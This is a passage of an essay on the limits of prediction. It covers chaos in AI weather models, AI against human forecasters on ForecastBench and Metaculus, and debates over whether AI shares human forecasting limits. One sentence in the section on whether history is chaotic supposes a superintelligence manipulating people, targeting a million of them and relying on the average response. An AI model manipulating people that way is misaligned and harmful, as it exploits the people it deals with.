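Another way to test the limit is to make a tiny change to a model's starting state and measure how quickly the forecasts diverge. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, did this with six AI models and a physics-based model called ICON, using changes a thousandth the size of the uncertainty in today's weather measurements. In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mostly where it was raining. In coarser versions, shrinking the initial error eventually stopped extending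 the forecast horizon, which levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour consistently. In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, the differences grew slowly from the start, and each reduction in the initial error extended the horizon by as much as the one before. Taken literally, this would mean that weather is predictable without limit. Other models showed fast early growth, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. In two of them, it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

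Selz and Craig suspect that the training data is the cause. Its reconstructions of past weather contain errors about a thousand times larger than the changes in the test, so a network cannot learn from them how tiny errors grow. The researchers have seen no sign yet that this harms everyday forecasts, which start with much larger errors.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the missing error growth is part of the reason these models forecast so well. The training data leave out small, fast motions, and a network can learn their average effect on large weather patterns without reproducing the errors they cause. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that advance the forecast 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed rapid error growth,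 somewhat like ICON's, but was useful for only 2.0 days.

The 1-hour version has to run 24 times as often to cover the same period, which complicates that comparison because its own mistakes have more chances to accumulate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues got better evidence from a simplified artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, where they could control exactly what was in the networks' training data. Networks trained on complete data reproduced the fast error growth, but predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on those variables at longer intervals.

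Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained neural networks to run the weather backwards, and one network worked out useful patterns for 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible with the full equations of a system that loses energy to friction, because errors grow extremely fast when the calculation runs backwards. The result suggests that the networks have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

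Newer models that generate a range of possible forecasts do somewhat better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them on five days of weather and found that errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. The early growth of small errors was still a problem, most clearly in NeuralGCM. It was the only one of the four that started with much smaller differences than the physics-based forecast at the scale of about 400 km, and those differences shrank when they should have grown quickly.

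AI has therefore improved forecasts within the horizon, but nobody has used it to forecast daily weather reliably a month ahead. The models also cannot be used to determine how far the horizon could move. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may hardly affect large weather patterns, in which case omitting them from the AI models is justified. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question. Their position seems safer because the AI models produce conflicting results, and some of those results depend on the type of chip.

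### What stays predictable in a chaotic system

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos, which limits prediction in pinball and weather, also tightly limits some abilities of a superintelligence, by which they mean a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. If it can't predict what a chaotic system will do, it can't use such predictions to plan, and its intelligence becomes much less useful there.

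Averages can be predictable even when details are not. An arcade owner who cannot predict a single bounce of a pinball can still estimate how long a game usually lasts. Lorenz made the same point about climate in 1975. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next winter, but it may be possible to forecast whether the winter will be colder than usual, because sea temperatures change slowly and influence the weather for months. He also thought that a forecast of no ice age within the next century would almost surely be right.

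Averages are not always reliable, though. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems whose statistics change unpredictably, and others that can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. Lorenz thought the climate might be a related kind of system, one that stays in a glacial or interglacial state for a very long time and then switches. An average from one state would poorly predict conditions in the other.

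Some parts of a chaotic system behave regularly. Heninger explains that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They avoid the disks where nobody can predict the bounces. Critics in the online discussion of Heninger's post, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, used this against its argument. One reviewer accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion about skill, quoting a remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Another commenter asked whether a horizon of 13 bounces, or 1,200, would have shown that skill has no ceiling; if not, the calculation doesn't support the conclusion.

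This criticism is right about pinball, where players can choose easy shots and correct the ball's path as they go. It is weaker when the outcome that matters is itself chaotic. For example, a farmer who needs to know whether hail will fall on a particular field in three months cannot switch to an easier question.

Critics also reply that the argument proves too much, since people face the same chaos and still make successful plans. Chaos would leave a superintelligence little room to improve on us only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. The AI weather models are evidence that people had not, because the models forecast better using the same forty years of data that meteorologists had been studying.

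### Whether history is chaotic

Heninger and Johnson's argument is most relevant to human affairs if people themselves are chaotic. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic noise into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, which might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate a person precisely over a long period. That would be little protection against a system that approaches a million people and needs only a tenth of them to respond, because it could rely on the average response.

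Applying the horizon formula to history requires knowing λ, the rate at which errors grow, and nobody has measured it. If a government learned to measure the state of a country's politics a thousand times more accurately, its errors would take about ten more doublings to reach the same size. Its forecasts would reach ten months further if errors double every month, or a century further if they double every ten years. Meteorologists estimate the rate by running a model twice from nearly identical states, but no model of a society is accurate enough for that, and nobody can rerun history.

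Errors in human affairs may not grow at a single, steady rate. If a bus driver falls ill, the company sends a replacement, and the disruption is gone by the next day. But if an assassin's bullet misses a president by a centimetre, the effects may last for decades.

Chaos affects history through the weather. In June 1944 the Allied commanders postponed the D-Day landings by a day because of a storm. Nobody could have forecast that storm in January, so nobody could have known then that the landings would be on 6 June instead of 5 June. But the invasion did not depend on one storm, and German commanders had been expecting an invasion for months.

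## How accurately AI systems forecast events in 2026

Since nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for politics or markets, researchers collect probabilities from people and AI systems and compare their accuracy once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, and the forecasting website Metaculus with tournaments. On both, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters by the end of 2026. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with answers due within weeks or months.

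### The two halves of ForecastBench

Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates using regularly updated figures such as share prices and interest rates. The other half are market questions, which come from sites where people bet on events or forecast them, including Polymarket and Metaculus. One market question, cited in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), is whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. Language models have an advantage on dataset questions because they can quickly look up past data and work out how often something has happened. Market questions more often call for judgement about a one-off event.

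AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, discards old or irrelevant results, and gets forecasts from several language models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces a final probability.

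The institute concluded that the best AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters, but not that they had overtaken them. Cassi's overall result had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, and a test with too few questions can miss a real one.

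### Comparing answers to different questions

The superforecasters and today's AI systems did not answer the same questions. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, while AI systems keep answering new questions. A raw comparison would favour whoever had the easier questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. With the figures from August 2026, the adjustment for market questions works like this:

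1. The superforecasters' Brier score (lower is better) was 0.0830 on the 57 market questions from their round that had answers by then.
2. The market prices for the same questions scored 0.1003. The superforecasters therefore beat the market by 0.0173.
3. Across all the market questions on ForecastBench, market prices scored 0.0769. Subtracting 0.0173 gives 0.0596, an estimate of how the superforecasters would have done on the whole set.

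Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the errors of the forecasters who answered them.

The method assumes that the superforecasters' lead over the market would be the same on easier or harder questions. Dominus checked this and found that forecasters in general do better, relative to the market, when the market is unsure. But adjusting for the mix of questions the superforecasters received only raises their lead from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The small sample of 57 questions is a bigger weakness. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, and those 57 questions count as much toward the overall score as the superforecasters' 521 dataset questions.

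### What a score of 68.8 means

ForecastBench now publishes its results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed because few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. The formula is

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

In October 2026, Harford reported an index of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI. The AI's index corresponds to a Brier score of ((100 − 68.8) / 100)² = 0.312² ≈ 0.097.

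| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always saying 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

A forecaster would match the best AI's score of 68.8 by giving a 68.8% chance to everything that happened and a 31.2% chance to everything that did not. That is far from certainty, though how far depends on the scale. The best AI is 38% of the way from constant 50% forecasts to perfect foresight on the index, and 61% of the way on the Brier score. Many of the questions are also fairly easy. On about half of the market questions, the market price is already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

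Forecasters' index values can be compared only if they come from the same day. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the figure in step 3 of the adjustment. Market prices had been less accurate on the newer questions, so the same lead over the market produced a lower index.

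Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index rewards honest forecasts just as the Brier score does. A reader pointed out that it doesn't, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. On a single question, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 for forecasting 70% and 70 for forecasting 100%. The mistake does not change the ranking, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

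### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same new questions in the same season. One team consists of ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site, and the other of the ten best bots, or automated forecasting systems. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky answers to the shared ones. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 season, in which the teams shared 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question, saw one another's forecasts and could discuss them. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts or discussions.

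For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of *b*/*p*, where *b* is the probability the bots gave to what happened and *p* is the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. For each score, the last column of the table shows the probability the bots would have given to what happened if the professionals had given it 60%.

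| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if professionals said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither season of 2026. The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could still have a modest real advantage.

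The gap did not close steadily. It was wider in mid-2025 than when the series began, and anyone extending the trend then would have expected the bots to fall further behind.

The best people still forecast better than the best bots. In Wilson's individual rankings for summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Larger teams of bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals.

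Metaculus also runs an open contest each season, the Metaculus Cup. In the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, people came first and second and an AI came third. Alexander thought luck had played a large part (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). In September, the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won a seasonal Cup for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

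On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has changed his mind, but he still compares the Cup to an exhibition match. When many bots enter, there is a good chance that one will do well by luck, so the team comparison is better evidence than a Cup win.

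### Whether the human side got a fair test

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast*, from July 2026, objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from 2024. The superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in very little time. About eight people forecast each question, whereas even a basic client project at the company uses at least 16.

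These are fair objections, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

The Metaculus tournaments address much of the criticism, because the professionals forecast at the same time as the bots and could work together. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus to support its own position, because the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". That was true of the results available at the time, but the professionals and bots were almost level in the two seasons Metaculus has reported since.

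Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the markets and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI only matched the markets, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the markets were in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. Rates were cut, but this was only a small success for the superforecasters. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by 0.0064 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.1536 if it doesn't, so one failure would cancel out 24 such successes.

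Superforecasters have also beaten a market more recently. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, with one race still too close to call. The sample is tiny, and Iowa alone, where superforecasters gave the winner 52% and Polymarket gave him 43%, accounts for about two fifths of the gap. The comparison also doesn't include an AI system, so it provides little evidence on whether AI has reached parity with human forecasters.

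### Whether AI only copies the market

ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In 2025 results from Bastani and colleagues, GPT-4.5's answers were so close to these prices that Good Judgment suspects newer systems of copying them too.

Dominus measured how much the market price helps AI models forecast. On market questions, ForecastBench's own simple test models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' adjustments made their forecasts worse.

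Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market, and 442 of them did significantly worse. With so many entries, a few will look better than the market by luck, so he used a stricter standard than usual. No entry beat the market by that standard.

The finding is less damaging to AI than it sounds. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to meeting the stricter standard, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, and both would pass the ordinary test. Dominus accepts that the ordinary test is fair for these two because other people had singled them out before he began. If the stricter standard shows that AI can't beat the market, it shows the same about superforecasters, who also saw the prices (one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right").

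The test was also harder than Dominus describes. The scoring compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, whereas he says it uses the price forecasters were shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084. Against the older price, Cassi and the superforecasters would probably have had larger leads, and fewer of the other entries would have looked worse than the market.

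### Forecasts for years ahead

ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of those with known answers are short-range. No current AI system has a ten-year record, and by the time one does, it will be obsolete. Developers can test a model on past events instead, but its training data may contain the answers, and instructing the model to ignore them works poorly.

Human forecasters have longer track records than AI systems. Before identifying the first superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from political and economic experts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner reported that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead.

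Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are more encouraging for somewhat shorter periods. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did substantially better than educated members of the public, so forecasting skill still makes a difference almost three years ahead. But both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Popper's argument would lead us to expect such mistakes, because they concern future knowledge.

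Forecasts don't always get worse with distance. Suppose that a government has a 20% chance of falling each year and that nobody can know more than this. Even the best possible forecaster would then expect these Brier scores on the question of whether it will still be in office:

| Time ahead | Chance that it is still in office | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 0.02 |
| 1 year | 80% | 0.16 |
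| 3 years | 51% | 0.25 |
| 10 years | 11% | 0.10 |

Whether a current government will still be in power is hardest to forecast about three years ahead. Longer forecasts are easier because the government will probably be gone by then, but forecasting who will be in power in ten years may be hopeless. An average score for ten-year forecasts would therefore depend heavily on which questions it included.

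### What the tests leave out

Brier scores are a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events. Suppose a type of disaster has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and a forecaster puts it at 0.1%. That forecast is ten times too low, but its expected Brier score is only 0.00008 worse than that of a 1% forecast. Detecting the error with ordinary statistical confidence would take about 2,000 independent questions of the same kind. A system could therefore match superforecasters on every leaderboard and still badly misjudge the risks that matter most to a government or an insurer.

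AI systems may also be weaker at conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the task. The institute is preparing a new test. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed top superforecasters.

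Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. Alexander gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election, which might be true only because a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats. Nobody can rerun an election to find out, so researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again to see the effect.

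Progress in AI seems unusually hard to forecast. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, before the end of the year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain by chance.

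All of these tests also begin with a question someone has already written. In 2019 an airline could have had excellent forecasts of fuel prices, wages and ticket sales and still have been unprepared for 2020 if nobody had asked about a pandemic. Good Judgment reports that when it tried using AI to write forecasting questions, the questions relied on data that didn't exist, set ambiguous conditions and missed the political context. Those trials took place before April 2026, and newer models may do better, but no benchmark measures how well AI systems write forecasting questions.

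### Why a shared plateau would not reveal a limit

People and AI systems now have almost the same score, but they may not have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, because both scores may include error that better forecasts would remove. The expected Brier score for a forecast *f* of an event with probability *p* is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is this reducible error. The second is irreducible error, which remains even when the forecast is exactly right.

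A leaderboard shows only the total error, not how much of it is reducible. A score of 0.097 could mean that every event had either an 11% or an 89% chance of happening and the forecasters gave the correct probability each time, in which case none of the error is reducible. It could also mean that the available evidence settled every question but the forecasters said 31% or 69% when they should have said 0% or 100%, which would make all of the error reducible.

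Checking calibration would distinguish these two cases, because events forecast at 89% would happen 89% of the time in the first, and events forecast at 69% would always happen in the second. But good calibration doesn't show that nobody could do better. Suppose a hundred juries have sealed their verdicts in envelopes, and half the verdicts are "guilty". People and AI systems that know only this would all give each defendant a 50% chance of a guilty verdict. They would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.25, however clever they were, but a clerk who had opened the envelopes would score 0.

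The probability *p* in the formula therefore depends on the forecaster's information. People and AI systems share much of this information. They read the same news and see the same market prices, language models learn from what people have written, and top human forecasters now use AI for research. People and AI systems could stop improving at the same level of accuracy because they lack the same facts or make the same mistakes.

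A better forecaster would prove that some of the old error was reducible, as AI weather models did by finding new patterns in data that meteorologists already had. The lack of a better forecaster is only weak evidence that the remaining error is irreducible, because someone may build one next year. Showing that an error is irreducible in principle takes a separate argument about how the events happen, such as the argument that quantum uncertainty limits how well anyone can predict a pinball's path.

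The accuracy of AI forecasts also shows no sign of levelling off yet. On ForecastBench, the best AI systems trailed the superforecasters by 2.7 index points when Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index, and by 0.1 in October 2026. Nobody has tested the superforecasters on ForecastBench since 2024, so their score can't reflect any improvement since then.

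## Whether machines share human limits or have their own

AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as the best human forecasters. Whether they will come to do better than people, or do worse on harder questions, depends on whether they share human limits and how close people already are to those limits.

Two forecasters can have the same upper limit on performance without performing equally well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with three games. In tic-tac-toe, almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, so no machine can do better. In chess, people play far below the limit, and the best program has been stronger than the best human since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so the limit on planning is low for everyone. People and machines have the same limit in each game, but only in chess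 can much better planning lead to much better play. The theorems that apply to every inference device also set a shared limit for people and machines, but they don't show how far below it either performs.

### The claim that AI can only look backwards

Some management scholars think machines are more limited than people. Felin and Sako, in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, argue that because AI learns from past data, it is "necessarily always backward-looking". They think people are capable of "counter-to-data" reasoning, which means they can reject evidence that seems conclusive and run experiments to produce new evidence. For example, investors and hotel experts dismissed the Airbnb founders' proposal to let travellers stay in strangers' homes. The founders believed it would work if strangers could trust each other, and they experimented until they had evidence that it did.

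Hanken's *AI can become your next strategic problem* summarises a similar argument by Dirk Lindebaum, Mikko Vesa and Frank den Hond. Algorithms can analyse only what has already happened, so they cannot allow for the unexpected, a serious weakness when business conditions change quickly.

Both AI and people have only past data from which to predict the future. Halley predicted his comet's return from past sightings. If relying on past data made foresight impossible, managers could not have it either. An argument that only machines lack foresight therefore requires another premise, that people can go beyond their evidence in a way machines cannot.

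In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything people had written by then. Nearly all of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Felin and Holweg argue that the model would call Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun a delusion, because the model can judge a claim only by how often similar claims appear in its training data.

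Most educated people in 1633 would have given the same answer. The thought experiment compares an ordinary machine with an extraordinary person, so it doesn't show that people in general have an ability that machines lack. The experiment also describes a model trained only to predict the next word. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers and reward correct answers, however rare those are in the training text.

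Felin and Holweg's main historical example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Other leading scientists agreed. In 1903, weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, the *New York Times* estimated that powered flight would take between one and ten million years. Felin and Holweg conclude that someone who matched beliefs to the evidence would have given up, and that the Wrights went ahead because they had a theory about which problems to solve: lift, propulsion and steering.

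Felin and Holweg admit that they chose an example in which the unlikely belief turned out to be right. Many inventors were just as confident in machines that never flew. The Wrights' belief also went against expert opinion but perhaps not against the most relevant data, because they had better evidence than LeConte's observations of birds, including the notebooks of Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer who died in a flying accident in 1896.

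Nor does a bold experiment require a belief that outruns the evidence. Suppose an experiment costs $1 million, has a 5% chance of working and would earn $100 million if it worked. The expected gain is

0.05 × $100 million − $1 million = $4 million.

Someone who accepts that the experiment will probably fail still has a good reason to try it. An AI system that drew only the conclusions its evidence supported could recommend the experiment for the same reason.

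A harder problem is knowing which evidence matters. LeConte looked at weight when he should have looked at wings and engines, and he could not have learned this from the data. Popper's argument about new concepts applies to LeConte as much as to a machine, since nobody can look for evidence about an idea that nobody has had.

Experiments give people an advantage over a model that can only read. The imaginary model of 1633 could not point a telescope at Jupiter, as Galileo did. But this limit comes from a lack of access, and people can remove it by connecting an AI system to a laboratory or letting it test two versions of a web page. Some systems already learn from data they create. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, studied human games and then played against itself, and professionals considered some of its moves creative and new.

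### What AI's discoveries have changed

Felin and Sako support their claim with simple puzzles that language models failed. One was "Alice has 4 brothers and 1 sister. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister, but many models answered one. Models also struggled to name the next letter in an alphabet with two letters swapped, a task people found easy.

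These results show what models from 2024 or earlier could not do, but they don't establish a limit on what machines could do in principle. Felin and Sako themselves write that complex problem-solving is out of AI's reach "at least for now". Felin and Holweg concede in a footnote that future AI might replicate the kind of reasoning they consider uniquely human.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the Millennium Problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the company's AI, Claude, until it got far ahead of him near the end. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude's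 training data could not have contained the proof, because nobody had found one. This refutes the claim that AI can only restate or recombine what people already know, unless "recombine" is broad enough to cover what mathematicians do.

A defender of the past-data argument could reply that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas investors may need ten years to find out whether a start-up was a good idea. This is fair, but it narrows the original claim to one about feedback, which is just as slow for human investors.

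Felin and Sako's evidence from venture capital has a similar weakness. They cite a study in which investors who used machine learning favoured companies resembling past successes, and those companies were less likely to become major successes. In another study, disagreement among expert judges was the best predictor of how much a start-up would eventually be worth. The first study shows that investors can use past data badly. The pattern in the second study also came from past data, and a program could use it by measuring how much the judges disagree.

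A better reason to expect machines to have extra limits is that language models need so much data. By Felin and Holweg's estimate, a child hears about 36.5 million words in five years, while developers trained the large models of early 2024 on about 13 trillion, roughly 350,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the models also learned law, chemistry and dozens of languages. But if AI systems need many examples to learn something, they will be at a disadvantage in decisions with few precedents, such as whether to launch a particular product in a particular market. Better training methods could reduce this disadvantage.

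### Whether complex systems defeat every model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a stronger claim, that AI will never equal human intelligence for mathematical reasons:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets a computer reproduce it.
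3. So no computer can equal human intelligence.

Economies and societies are complex systems too, so the second premise also suggests that machines cannot predict them well.

The argument depends on what "reproduce" means. If it means copying what a particular brain does from moment to moment, the second premise may well be true. According to AI Impacts, chaos in networks of neurons can make tiny errors grow so quickly that even the best possible copy of a brain would behave differently from the original within about a second.

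But a machine can match an ability without copying the system that has it. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling a grandmaster's brain, and AI weather models forecast well without reproducing the fine detail of the atmosphere, which is itself a complex system. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the most plausible version of the second premise.

If no mathematical model can capture an election, human foresight is limited too, and human forecasters must be using looser methods such as past frequencies, comparisons and rules of thumb. AI systems can also use these methods, and their scores suggest that they do so about as well as people do.

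People might still have an advantage in predicting other people. AI Impacts suggests that we predict someone's behaviour partly by putting our own brain into a similar state, which works because human brains are built alike. A machine with a different structure can't do this directly. However, Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites research in which a program judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. This shows that a similar brain is not always necessary, although personality is easier to judge than what someone will decide next week.

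### Why an advantage might shrink with distance

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, expect AI to surpass people at programming, design and parts of science. They doubt that it will have much of an advantage in long-range strategy. Even the best forecast gets worse as the horizon lengthens, and once it is no better than a simple rule anyone could apply, extra intelligence brings little benefit.

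Suppose a person's forecast of a chaotic system starts with an error of 1/16 and an AI's starts with an error of 1/64. Both errors double every month, and a forecast with an error of 1 is no better than the long-run average.

| Months ahead | Person's error | AI's error | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
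| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The AI system has no advantage after six months, and halving its starting error would add only one month. This supports Barak and Edelman's conclusion about very long horizons. But the AI's lead over the person grows until four months, when the person's forecast has just become useless and the AI's is still fairly good.

Barak and Edelman allow for this by saying that AI will have a "sweet spot" at a horizon that is not too long. Their argument therefore depends on how far ahead strategic questions require a forecast. A company may need to know what its market will be like in three years. If skilled forecasters can see four years ahead, a better forecaster could be very valuable, but if nobody can see beyond one year, it makes little difference whether a person or an AI is in charge.

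Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army tests of cognitive ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average for Swedish men, economists 1.0, and lawyers and judges 0.9. Members of parliament scored 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85, although they earned about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

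AI Impacts replies that boards and voters also choose leaders for other qualities, such as charisma. If few people have both exceptional charisma and an exceptional test score, leaders will have lower scores than doctors even if intelligence is just as useful in both jobs. In the Swedish figures, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 for the smallest companies to 0.6 for medium-sized ones and 0.85 for the largest. This is another difficulty for Barak and Edelman's argument, because they count decisions that involve more people as longer-range, which should make intelligence matter less at the head of a large company.

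Barak and Edelman's argument about training is more persuasive. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gets rewards for good results, works poorly when the reward comes only after a long series of steps. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system completes ten steps 60% of the time but a hundred steps only 0.6% of the time. A company also cannot rerun last year with a different strategy, the way a chess program can replay a position with a different move.

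This is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster at writing software than at running a company. It doesn't show that people have an advantage, because chief executives can't replay last year either, and each sees the results of only a few long-range decisions in a career.

Barak and Edelman think the important comparison is between a company run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI leadership to give the first company little or no advantage. AI Impacts thinks that people helped by narrower AI would probably still be at a disadvantage, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. It also points out that simple rules can be hard to discover and apply well. In its view, Barak and Edelman show that the difference in skill may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

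### Why there may be plenty of room above human skill

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are near them. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of signals in neurons all restrict human intelligence. None of these depends on how predictable the world is, so it would be a coincidence if the human brain had stopped improving just where further intelligence stopped being useful.

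Sotala's argument starts from research on human experts, who learn to recognise patterns and use them to imagine what will happen next. In one case, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house moments before the floor collapsed. He didn't know there was a fire in the basement, but he sensed that something was wrong because the room was too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire, and water was having little effect.

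This kind of skill develops only where there are reliable patterns and quick feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often have neither. But weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed the theory that made it a science, so other fields that look unpredictable to people may also contain patterns that a better observer could use.

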